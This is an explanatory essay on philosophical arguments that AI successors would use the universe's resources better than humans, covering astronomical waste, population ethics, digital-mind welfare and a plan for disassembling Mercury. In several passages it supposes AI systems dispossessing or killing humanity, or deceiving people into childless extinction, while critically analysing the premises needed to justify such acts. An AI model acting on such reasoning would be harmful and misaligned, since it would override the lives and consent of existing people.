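# Arguments that AI successors would put the universe's resources to better use

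## What a better-use argument says and what it could justify

A better-use argument is an argument that resources should pass to whoever would produce more value with them. European writers made such arguments about farmland long before computers existed. Some philosophers, roboticists and technologists now make them on behalf of AI successors, AI systems or populations of AI minds that would take over humanity's leading place. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* applies the idea to the whole planet. Shiller argues that the effort, land, energy and raw materials that keep human beings alive are finite, and that people could use them more effectively for artificial creatures with better lives. He concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction, peacefully and by choice, and leave the resources to them.

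Other writers begin with the same comparison and propose only that AI use asteroids and stars where nobody lives. Still others make arguments that would let AI take what living people need. Their conclusions differ because a better-use argument has several premises, and its defenders do not all hold the same ones.

### The premises

The efficiency premise is that AI would get more value than humans do from the same unit of matter or energy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) illustrate it in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. In their example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds (minds running on computer hardware) for a year, which adds up to 120 months of digital life. If a month of digital life is as good as a month of human life, the same energy yields 120 times as much well-being when it sustains digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom call a being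 with this kind of advantage a super-beneficiary. The figure of 120 is hypothetical, but they think some large advantage is likely, partly because software is easy to copy wherever there is hardware to run it, and partly because digital minds could think much faster than humans.

The waste premise is that the resource is now idle or poorly used, which are very different complaints. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) is concerned with idle resources, such as suns heating empty rooms and unused energy disappearing into black holes. Nobody would have to give anything up for that energy to be used. Shiller's land and energy, by contrast, already support people, and count as wasted only by comparison with what artificial creatures could do with them. Yet the two cases hardly differ in the amount of value lost. On the figures above, leaving a human's monthly energy idle forgoes 120 months of digital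 life, while spending it on the human forgoes a net 119, because the human gets one month of life from it.

The argument needs a third premise to get from "AI would use this better" to "AI may have this". In a modest version, anyone may use what nobody holds. A stronger version gives the present holders a reason to hand the resource over. In the strongest version, whoever would use it best may take it, even if the holders object. According to Shulman and Bostrom, if super-beneficiaries already existed and everyone complied, a simple utilitarian would conclude that people ought to transfer everything to them and let humanity perish, unless humans were still useful as a means. Many ethical theories reject this. A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong however much good they do, will often say that giving away one's own possessions is admirable but optional, and that giving away other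 people's is forbidden. Philosophers call this kind of prohibition a side constraint.

### Expansion, voluntary replacement and dispossession

The mildest conclusion is expansion, which means using matter and energy that no existing person owns, occupies or depends on. A barren asteroid is a typical example. If machines dismantle it and build computers from the metal, no one on Earth loses anything.

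Voluntary replacement goes further, with humanity choosing to die out and leave its resources to AI. For example, the members of a last human generation might all decide to have no children, then live out comfortable lives and keep everything they own until they die. Shiller has roughly this in mind, and explicitly rules out forcing the change on people who do not want it.

Dispossession means taking from existing people, without their consent, what they hold or need to live. For example, AI systems might surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a large set of collectors that captures much or all of a star's light. If the swarm left no gap for the Earth, crops would fail and people would starve. This would be dispossession because people need the light to live, even though nobody owns sunlight and the AI systems would have seized no farms.

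The line between the last two conclusions matters even to people who would welcome human extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes the philosopher David Benatar's distinction between "killing-extinction" and "dying-extinction". Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if there were no more people, but he accepts only a dying-extinction, in which people stop having children. Killing-extinction is the extreme case of dispossession, which also includes lesser acts such as taking half the world's farmland.

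Whether replacing humans with AI counts as "human extinction" depends on how "humanity" is defined. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes AI. On that definition, an AI that killed every member of *Homo sapiens* and took their place would not have caused human extinction. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must survive but disagree about whether AI may dispossess the humans now alive.

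It can also be unclear what counts as consent. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone in the world not to have children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If the AI used good arguments and coerced no one, Torres expects no objection from people who think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. If the AI had lied, the same people would still die childless at the same ages, but it would be hard to call the extinction voluntary.

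### Why efficiency is not enough

Even if AI successors would use resources far more efficiently than humans, that does not settle what may happen to the asteroid, the last generation or the crops. Similarly, the fact that a farmer could grow twice as much wheat in a neighbour's field does not settle who may plough it. Justifying expansion also requires that nobody holds the asteroid and that creating value there is permissible, or worth doing. Voluntary replacement requires that people have a reason to prefer better-off successors to descendants of their own, and that they actually agree. Dispossession requires that the extra value override the claims of the people who lose.

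Critics also sometimes fail to separate these steps. *Eigenism* (2026), which rejects the argument, summarises it as the claim that if the resources behind one expensive and fragile human life could support many contented digital minds, then by utilitarian logic humanity should replace itself. That conclusion depends on utilitarianism, which is a large additional premise.

John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) used labour as the connecting step instead. Locke argued that whoever tills unclaimed land makes it their own and benefits everyone else, since ten cultivated acres can yield as much as a hundred left to nature. His condition was that there be "enough, and as good left in common for others". On English commons he also required the consent of the other commoners. Yet he called uncultivated land in America waste while acknowledging that people lived there, so his condition gave little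 protection to people whose way of using land he did not count as use.

### Total utilitarianism and person-affecting views

Modern versions of the argument usually replace labour with well-being, so much depends on whose well-being counts. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, including that of newly created beings. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) gives the value of an outcome containing *n* individuals with lifetime welfare *u*₁ to *u*ₙ as *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ (notation lightly simplified). On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway.

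Suppose that only two people exist, Ana and Ben, and that they can do without a nearby asteroid but not without sunlight.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Digital minds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the asteroid alone | 8 | 6 | none | 14 |
| Create minds on the asteroid | 8 | 6 | 10, at 5 each | 64 |
| Create more minds with the humans' sunlight too | 1 | 1 | 20, at 5 each | 102 |

A total utilitarian ranks the last outcome highest because the ten additional minds add 50 points, while Ana and Ben lose 12 between them. Someone with a person-affecting view looks only at the columns for Ana and Ben and ranks it lowest. On this view, the additional minds do not offset the loss, because without this outcome they would not have existed to miss out. The two views disagree far less about the asteroid. The total utilitarian wants to use it, and the person-affecting theorist has no objection but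 sees no reason to do so unless Ana or Ben gains something.

Total utilitarianism in this sense only ranks outcomes, and Mogensen keeps such rankings separate from questions of right and wrong action. To justify taking the sunlight, one must add that it is right to bring about whichever outcome ranks highest, even when doing so harms people.

Person-affecting views also protect existing people less securely than the table suggests. Suppose Ana and Ben allow the first ten minds, and someone then proposes diverting the sunlight to them, which would raise each from 5 to 7. Because the minds now exist, their total gain of 20 points counts, and it exceeds the humans' loss of 12. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore favour the transfer. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, the complications that person-affecting principles introduce no longer apply once the super-beneficiaries exist. Existing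 people who foresee this have a reason not to create such minds.

The strict person-affecting view has an implication that most people will reject. Climate policy changes which people are later born, so on this view, Shulman and Bostrom note, there is no moral reason to limit warming for the sake of future generations. The looser principle of neutrality holds that adding lives worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Mogensen presents a problem for it from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose one person has welfare 5, and a second is added with welfare 1. By neutrality, the result is no worse than before. Now suppose both people move to 4. That is surely an improvement, since the same people exist, the total is higher and they share it equally. So two people at 4 cannot be worse than one person at 5, even though the original person has lost a point and the only other change,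 the new life, was supposed to be neutral.

Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because the added life swallows up the loss. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the principle against dispossession. The principle gives no positive reason to create happy beings at an existing person's expense, but under it we may also be unable to say that doing so makes things worse.

### Whether digital minds can have welfare

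The numbers above depend on the assumption that a digital mind's life can go well or badly for it. Shulman and Bostrom explicitly assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. Shiller makes a similar assumption and grants that it may be the most controversial part of the case.

If computers can't have welfare, the efficiency premise fails for every argument that measures value by well-being, because computers would produce none from any amount of energy. Doubt about whether they can have welfare weakens the premise less. Someone who gives digital welfare a 1% chance, and multiplies values by their probabilities, still expects 1.2 months of well-being (1% of 120 months) from the energy that gives a human one month. But if digital lives were miserable, more of them would make things worse according to total utilitarianism and many of its rivals.

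In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and 65% that someone will have created one by 2100. Respondents disagreed about whether the minds' welfare would be positive overall, though they leaned slightly that way. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups and warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously, so the 90% is best read as the opinion of that community.

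In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane attacks the main reason for such confidence, which is computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. He argues that appealing to this view in the debate begs the question, and that defenders of future AI sentience confuse simulating a thing with making a copy of it. He objects to the idea of minds made by computation and treats the broader idea of an artificial mind as a separate matter.

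Much of the public dispute concerns only present systems. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, flatly denies that AIs are conscious or can suffer, and criticises the AI company Anthropic for writing that it is unsure whether its model Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter in their own right. Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, finds confident statements on either side dubious. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still "largely hypothetical". None of this refutes a better-use argument, because its defenders are talking about minds that have not been built yet. Crane's objection is more serious for them, since it would apply to any future mind that consisted only of computation.

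A better-use argument may not need AIs to be conscious. On some theories, a being fares well when it gets what it wants or succeeds in its projects, and *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that an AI might have welfare in this sense without feeling anything. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that welfare without experience is possible. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* also claims only that such a system would deserve direct moral consideration, which does not amount to full moral status or even protection from being shut down, much less a claim on anyone's land or sunlight.

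### Questions for each case

Anyone who meets a better-use argument can first ask what is wasted, and whether that resource is idle or just supports less value than it could. They can then ask who holds it now, counting those who depend on it as well as those who own it. Finally, they can ask what may be taken, and whether the people who would lose it have to agree.

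## Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Astronomical Waste* in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003. Bostrom argues that a civilisation with very advanced technology could use the energy of the stars to support people living good lives, so each year of delay has an opportunity cost. He calculates the size of this loss, and then argues that it gives most utilitarians almost no reason to hurry.

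### How many lives a second of delay costs

Bostrom limits the calculation to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes that it contains 10¹³ stars. He uses an estimate from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. He estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, and thinks that simulating a convincing environment would require little additional computing power.

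Dividing 10⁴² by 10¹⁷ gives 10²⁵ simulated human minds per star, and multiplying by 10¹³ stars gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. If each lives about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, Bostrom offers a second version of the argument that assumes only biological humans, with an average star supporting 10¹⁰ of them. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay means more than 10¹³ fewer lives. He also mentions a higher figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which Milan Ćirković derived from the rate at which entropy increases, but sets it aside because no known technology comes close to using all the energy involved.

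These totals represent a loss of value only if the lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since people commonly think that most present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. His argument also depends on a theory of value that adds up welfare across people, so that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are happy, and that does not discount future welfare. The theory need not be utilitarian. Someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty can accept the argument if they think more of these things in more lives is better.

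### Why safety comes before speed

Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add 10²⁹ lives, which hardly any charity could match. This seems to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible, but humanity might also fail to settle the supercluster at all. Bostrom calls this danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

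Delay loses a thin slice of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He gives no working beyond the remark that galaxies last for billions of years, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the stars stay usable for *T* years, that a settled universe produces value at a steady rate, and that humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to settle it. Expected value is then proportional to *pT*. If people delay for *d* years and thereby raise the probability by 0.01, expected value becomes proportional to (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*). The delay is worthwhile as long as

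*d* < 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

Since *p* + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, the limit is always at least 0.01*T*. If *T* is a billion years, the limit is at least 10 million years, and it rises to 20 million if humanity starts with a 49% chance. A longer future also raises the limit. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill put the last conventional star formation trillions of years away, and a *T* of one trillion years would make the limit at least 10 billion years.

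The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on astronomical waste (2023) reaches a similar result from the age of the universe, drawing on a post by the researcher Paul Christiano. The universe has existed for roughly 10 billion years, so one would not expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential each year, even allowing for the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach. A decade of delay would then lose about a billionth of the total. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe over the same decade is an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times more. Accelerationists who cite only the losses from delay leave out this comparison.

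The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. Bostrom used it for the loss caused by delay, but according to the wiki entry, writers who cite it in support of protecting the long-term future usually mean the loss if expansion fails or goes badly. Carl Shulman, for example, used it in 2012 for what the world would lose if an asteroid suddenly killed everyone. The change is understandable, because Bostrom's own argument leads to a concern with extinction, but the phrase can now mean either a loss of one part in 10 billion per year or a loss of everything. The entry suggests calling the larger loss "astronomical stakes".

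In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepts that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but denies that Bostrom has shown that preventing existential catastrophes is the best way to realise it. Many other actions might affect how well the future goes. A civilisation could survive, settle every star and still do much less good than it could have, so it also matters who settles them and what they value.

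### Why living people might prefer to hurry

Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. They do not count the 10³⁸ lives as a loss in themselves. If nobody now alive will live to see the colonies, sudden extinction does harm by cutting existing lives short, by an average of perhaps 40 years each, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom considers this a very large disaster, but roughly on the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several.

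However, medicine might learn to halt ageing within the lifetime of some people now living. Bostrom thinks technology forecasts have been so unreliable that it would be overconfident to give this a probability below about 1%. People who survived long enough might live for billions of subjective years. It is less clear how much the extra resources would benefit them. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But additional years and greater mental powers may lose their value more slowly than additional money does, in which case even a small chance of them is worth a great deal.

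A person-affecting utilitarian therefore needs the people now alive to survive, not just the species. A safe transition that takes 200 years would satisfy a total utilitarian but come too late for everyone living today. So the person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the near-certainty of death from old age, which gives them a reason for speed that the total utilitarian lacks.

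Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this case out in detail for AI far more capable than humans. The simplest model has two options, which are to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

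(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Most real decisions are about when to launch, so Bostrom also accounts for safety research that lowers the risk over time. Waiting a year exposes people to about a 2.5% chance of dying, and is worthwhile only while research reduces the danger by a comparable amount. On his formula, if the risk falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%. Very slow progress can favour an earlier launch, because waiting then reduces the risk so little.

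Other assumptions change the dates. In the basic model, valuing later years less favours a later date, as does placing less value on each additional year in an already long life. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier date. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment.

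In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But the paper does not retract the 2003 argument. Bostrom had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal point of view as well, but according to a note accompanying the online version, he set this aside for later work that might never happen. On the forum LessWrong, he says he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and sees it as one possible component of a more complex view. The paper also excludes digital minds with moral status. It treats AI as a kind of doctor for existing people, with no claim of its own to anything they have.

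Even so, a model that counts only existing people does not protect each of them. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give 1,400 years of life to each of the other 3% would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Bostrom does not recommend such a launch, and says that the analysis does not on its own imply any policy. But the calculation does not rule out such a launch, so anyone who wants to forbid it needs a principle about how to treat individuals.

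### Doubts about the numbers

The 10-million-year figure assumes that if humanity escapes the present danger, it will enjoy the whole future. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have relied on similar assumptions without defending them. He grants them a broadly total utilitarian way of valuing outcomes, so his dispute is about risk and population.

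Existential risk recurs, and if humanity faces a risk *r* in each century, its probability of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ, which shrinks rapidly as *N* grows. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the present century's risk at 15 to 20%. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that if the risk stayed at 20% and each century were equally valuable, the expected future would be worth only four times as much as one century of human life. Eliminating the present century's risk would add the value of one more century. He also considers futures whose value grows as humanity expands. The figures are higher in these futures, but become astronomical only if the risk is low.

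Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed could fail if humanity faces the same risk of extinction after settling the stars. Suppose that risk is 20% per century both before and after settlement. Reducing it to 19% for one century raises the chance of surviving that century from 80% to 81%. Humanity would face the same danger while it waited to settle, so a delay of just under six years would cancel the benefit. In Bostrom's calculation, reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years.

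Thorstad's other main objection is that longtermists estimate how many people space could hold, when they should estimate how many it is likely to hold. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and he cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if this happens everywhere and continues. That is a serious problem for the claim that the stakes are astronomical. It matters less to the choice between safety and speed, because a smaller population reduces the losses from delay and from extinction in the same proportion.

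The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that the risk might fall almost to zero, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. If there is a 10% chance that such safety is achievable, and a 10% chance that a humanity saved from one disaster would reach it, then preventing the disaster is worth a hundredth of what it would be worth if safety were certain. A hundredth of a billion years is still 10 million years, far more than the four centuries in Thorstad's pessimistic model. The same reasoning applies to birth rates, since even a 1% chance that people or digital minds will fill the available space makes the expected population enormous.

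Thorstad finds little support for the idea that humanity is passing through a brief dangerous period. But the reply requires only a small probability that the idea is true, and I think it succeeds for someone who maximises expected value. Its weakness is that it has no obvious stopping point. Bentham's Bulldog goes on to argue that a one in a trillion chance of some vastly larger population would matter more than all the ordinary estimates, and that any chance of infinite value would matter more still. Readers who won't let such remote possibilities decide what they do can reject Bostrom's conclusion on the same grounds if they think a long and safe future is similarly improbable.

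### Discounting and uncreated lives

Bostrom says that his argument can accommodate some discounting of the future, but it can accommodate very little if the annual rate is constant. At 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10⁻⁴³ of a life today, so even 10³⁸ such lives would count for less than one life today. At that rate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a year or two of delay. A constant discount rate has the same effect on these calculations as a constant risk of extinction, so preserving the figure of 10 million years would require a rate of around one billionth per year.

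Utilitarians usually reply that pain is no less bad for happening later. A headache in the year 12000 will hurt as much as one today. This seems right to me about the value of outcomes, though people may still have stronger duties to those close to them. The discount rates in Bostrom's 2026 models measure something else, which is how much people care about later parts of their own lives. Someone can give distant welfare full weight and still doubt that anything done now will predictably affect it.

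A more basic objection is that failing to create someone is not a loss. The principle of neutrality implies that 10³⁸ additional happy lives would not make an outcome better, and Thorstad acknowledges that this principle may defeat the argument even when the numbers are astronomical. Bostrom partly concedes the point in his section on person-affecting views, where he gives a different recommendation to people who hold them. Defenders can reply with Broome's problem about "greedy" neutrality or with the example of climate policy. These are good reasons to doubt neutrality, but they don't establish that an empty galaxy is a tragedy on the scale Bostrom's numbers suggest. Many people will find that claim harder to believe than the claim that existing people should not be harmed.

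### What would turn it into a case for replacement

The starlight that Bostrom's paper describes as wasted is unused, and as far as anyone knows, it belongs to nobody. Bostrom admits that another civilisation is more likely to have settled parts of a larger region before humanity could arrive, and he restricts his estimate to one supercluster with this in mind. The beneficiaries are future human beings, biological or simulated with experiences like ours, so the argument supports expansion on behalf of humans.

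But his definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which, as Torres points out, also covers AI. The economics writer Matthew Barnett (2026) builds on this point in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He argues that an asteroid impact might leave nobody to settle the galaxy, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxy themselves. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He regards it as an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who would die, but denies that it would be an astronomical loss of the kind Bostrom described.

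Barnett uses this to argue for faster AI development, mainly for the sake of people now alive. He would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one. He does not want humans to be replaced, but his argument shows that a defender of replacement must first establish that minds quite unlike ours could produce as much value from the stars as our descendants would. If value depends on feeling and these minds could not feel anything, their success would waste the stars as completely as extinction would. Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion about consciousness, and adds that delay would help only if it permanently changed what kind of civilisation took over.

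That premise makes replacement less bad but not desirable. A positive case also needs the premise that AI would do better than humanity, or that humanity's continued presence would get in the way. One possible reason comes from Thorstad's point about birth rates: humans might never fill the space available to them, whereas people could program digital minds to value expansion. Thorstad says that those who want enormous future populations may therefore want to prioritise the safety of digital populations, even at the expense of future humans, and leaves readers to judge this. An argument for voluntary replacement would also need the premise that people have a reason to give way to whoever would create the larger total.

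Dispossession requires the further premise that it is right to secure the larger total by force. Even on Bostrom's biological estimate, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a thousandth of a second loses more than eight billion potential lives. Under this premise, killing everyone on Earth would therefore be justified if it brought settlement forward by that much and nothing else changed. *Astronomical Waste* does not endorse this, and anyone who accepts a side constraint against killing can accept every number in the paper and still reject the conclusion.

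Bostrom's preference for safety gives existing people some protection even without such a constraint. If there were a 1% chance that the successors would have no welfare, the reasoning behind his figure of 10 million years implies that a total utilitarian should be willing to wait that long to remove the doubt. But this protects humans only while the doubt remains, and only if leaving them in place does not endanger the long-term future.

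## Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to settle the universe from Mercury

Whether an AI successor in a hurry would need anything that people hold depends on where it would get its first materials and energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed answer. Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describe how a civilisation could take Mercury apart, build a Dyson swarm from the pieces, and use the swarm's power to launch self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach.

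Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. If humans could settle the universe, so could aliens. Even at half the speed of light, probes from more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago. Armstrong and Sandberg don't argue for replacing anyone, though they list total utilitarians among the groups that might want to attempt the project.

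Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, which means working out what future engineers could plausibly build within known physics. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task, and they expect self-replicating machines and AI within a few thousand years. Some forecasters expect a much shorter wait. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research group Epoch AI, quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI calls this a bold claim, but finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they automated AI research.

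### From one square kilometre to a Dyson swarm

The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines would use a tenth of the power to launch material into space. The rest would go into breaking up and refining rock, or be lost as heat. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the planet's material is suitable for solar collectors, and that turning rock into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years. A third of the sunlight each collector catches would reach Mercury as useful energy, which would power more mining and the building of more collectors.

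A rough calculation shows why the plan would go so fast. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts. After losses, about 300 million watts go into lifting material. Lifting a kilogram clear of Mercury's gravity takes about 9 million joules, so this power can launch 34 kilograms per second, or more than 5 billion kilograms in five years. At the planned 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the usable half would make almost 700 square kilometres of collectors. Each five-year cycle multiplies the power several hundred times, and six cycles are enough to surround the Sun.

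Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four years. Starting with an array 700 times smaller would add only about five years. The time needed to turn rock into a collector matters more. If it were ten years, the same reasoning would give a total of more than 50 years.

### Launching the probes

Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from whatever material it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg put the upper limit on its mass at 500 tonnes, based on a conservative design Robert Freitas published in 1980. They think 30 grams is reasonable, including the AI and the manipulator arms, because an acorn can weigh one gram and still build an oak that makes more acorns. The 30-gram figure is a guess about future technology, and it greatly affects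 how much energy the plan would need.

Coilguns or other fixed launchers would accelerate the probes, which would need to carry fuel only for slowing down on arrival. Even that is a lot of fuel, because a rocket also has to slow the fuel it has not yet burned. If the rocket must lose a speed *v*, and its fuel has a specific impulse *u* (in effect, the exhaust speed), with both measured as fractions of the speed of light, then

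launch mass / final mass = exp(artanh(*v*) / *u*).

For a fission rocket *u* is about 0.04, so stopping from half the speed of light requires a launch mass about a million times the final mass. The 30-gram replicator then needs a probe of about 31 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 35. The March 2013 preprint gives these figures for the main options:

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all launches |
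|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The times are based on a complete swarm using all its power for the launches, and they allow for losses in the swarm and the launchers. The six hours in the title is the time for the slowest of the three cases. With a 500-tonne replicator, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years.

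The plan sends additional probes at 99% of light speed because dust could destroy some of them. At that speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to survive the longest journey, and round this up to 40. But the number rises exponentially with the density of dust, and by their formula ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion probes for each of the most distant galaxies. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of the design.

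### Whether the heat would melt Mercury

Towards the end of the 31 years, machines on Mercury would be using a large share of the Sun's output, and most of that energy would turn into heat. A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much energy as it receives. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the plan, calculates that a planet as small as Mercury would need a surface temperature of about 97,000 kelvin (K) to radiate the Sun's entire output. Mercury's materials melt at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material the post considers melts at around 4,000 K.

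Heat therefore limits how fast the machines can work. The post generously assumes that they produce only as much heat energy as they use for lifting. On that assumption, removing the whole planet would take about 850 years with the surface at 2,000 K, and more than 50 years even at 4,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, which could make the job take several times longer.

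One reply is that the collectors would convert sunlight and send Mercury only usable power, rather than focusing the light on the planet. This is true, but machines on the surface would still turn most of that power into heat. A better reply, suggested in the post, is to use less of Mercury. The planned collectors are equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect that a film hundreds of times thinner, supported by struts, would probably do. Collectors a hundred times lighter would need 1% of the planet and less than 2% of the lifting energy, which would cut the 850 years to about 14.

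The launches also don't require a complete swarm. A swarm that caught 0.1% of the Sun's light could power all the fusion launches in about eight months. Even with the heavier collectors, building it would use only a thousandth of Mercury, which the machines could lift in a year or two at 2,000 K on the post's assumptions. The post also suggests mining asteroids, which are spread out and can shed heat more easily. The heat objection is a serious problem for the 31-year timetable, but a much smaller one for starting on Mercury.

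### What a delay costs

Even a delay of a few centuries puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Ord (2021), a philosopher at the same Oxford institute as Armstrong and Sandberg, explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that nothing leaving Earth today can ever reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the space in between grows too fast even for light to cross. He estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within this limit. His figure is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because he uses a newer estimate of how common galaxies are.

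The radius of the reachable region, measured in today's distances, shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 / 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord gives as roughly one in 5 billion. A one-year delay therefore puts 0.00000002% of the region out of reach, and a century's delay 0.000002%. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02%, and a billion years about 20%.

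In absolute terms, Ord's estimate amounts to losing three galaxies per year, or thousands of stars every second. Travelling faster later could not recover them.

The relevant measure depends on what the loss is compared with. The share lost is the right measure when the comparison is with a risk that the whole project fails, as in Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste" because the share lost each year is so small. A century's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one in 50 million.

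Better engineering can also justify a very long wait. The fusion probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan reach more than six times as many galaxies as the fission probes. On Ord's figures, waiting 10 billion years would put about 80% of the reachable galaxies out of range. So even a civilisation that needed 10 billion years to develop fusion rockets would reach more galaxies than one that left today with fission rockets.

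However, the share is a poor guide when the alternative has a fixed size, such as the lives of the eight billion people on Earth. Three galaxies could support far more people than that, so pointing out that 20 billion galaxies remain would not dissuade anyone willing to sacrifice humanity for a larger total. An argument that time pressure gives such a person no reason to harm anyone must show that the harm would not save time.

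Bostrom was concerned with wasted starlight, but Ord points out that less than 0.1% of the mass of stars will ever leave them as starlight. If a civilisation can release a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, for instance by dropping it into black holes, the light that escapes before the probes arrive is insignificant. Waiting to use the energy may even be better, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings. A joule used 500 billion years from now might in theory support a trillion times as much computation as it does today. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned this strategy, and that hardware may never work at such temperatures. But if the strategy is even partly right, a civilisation should send out probes quickly and wait before using the resources they reach.

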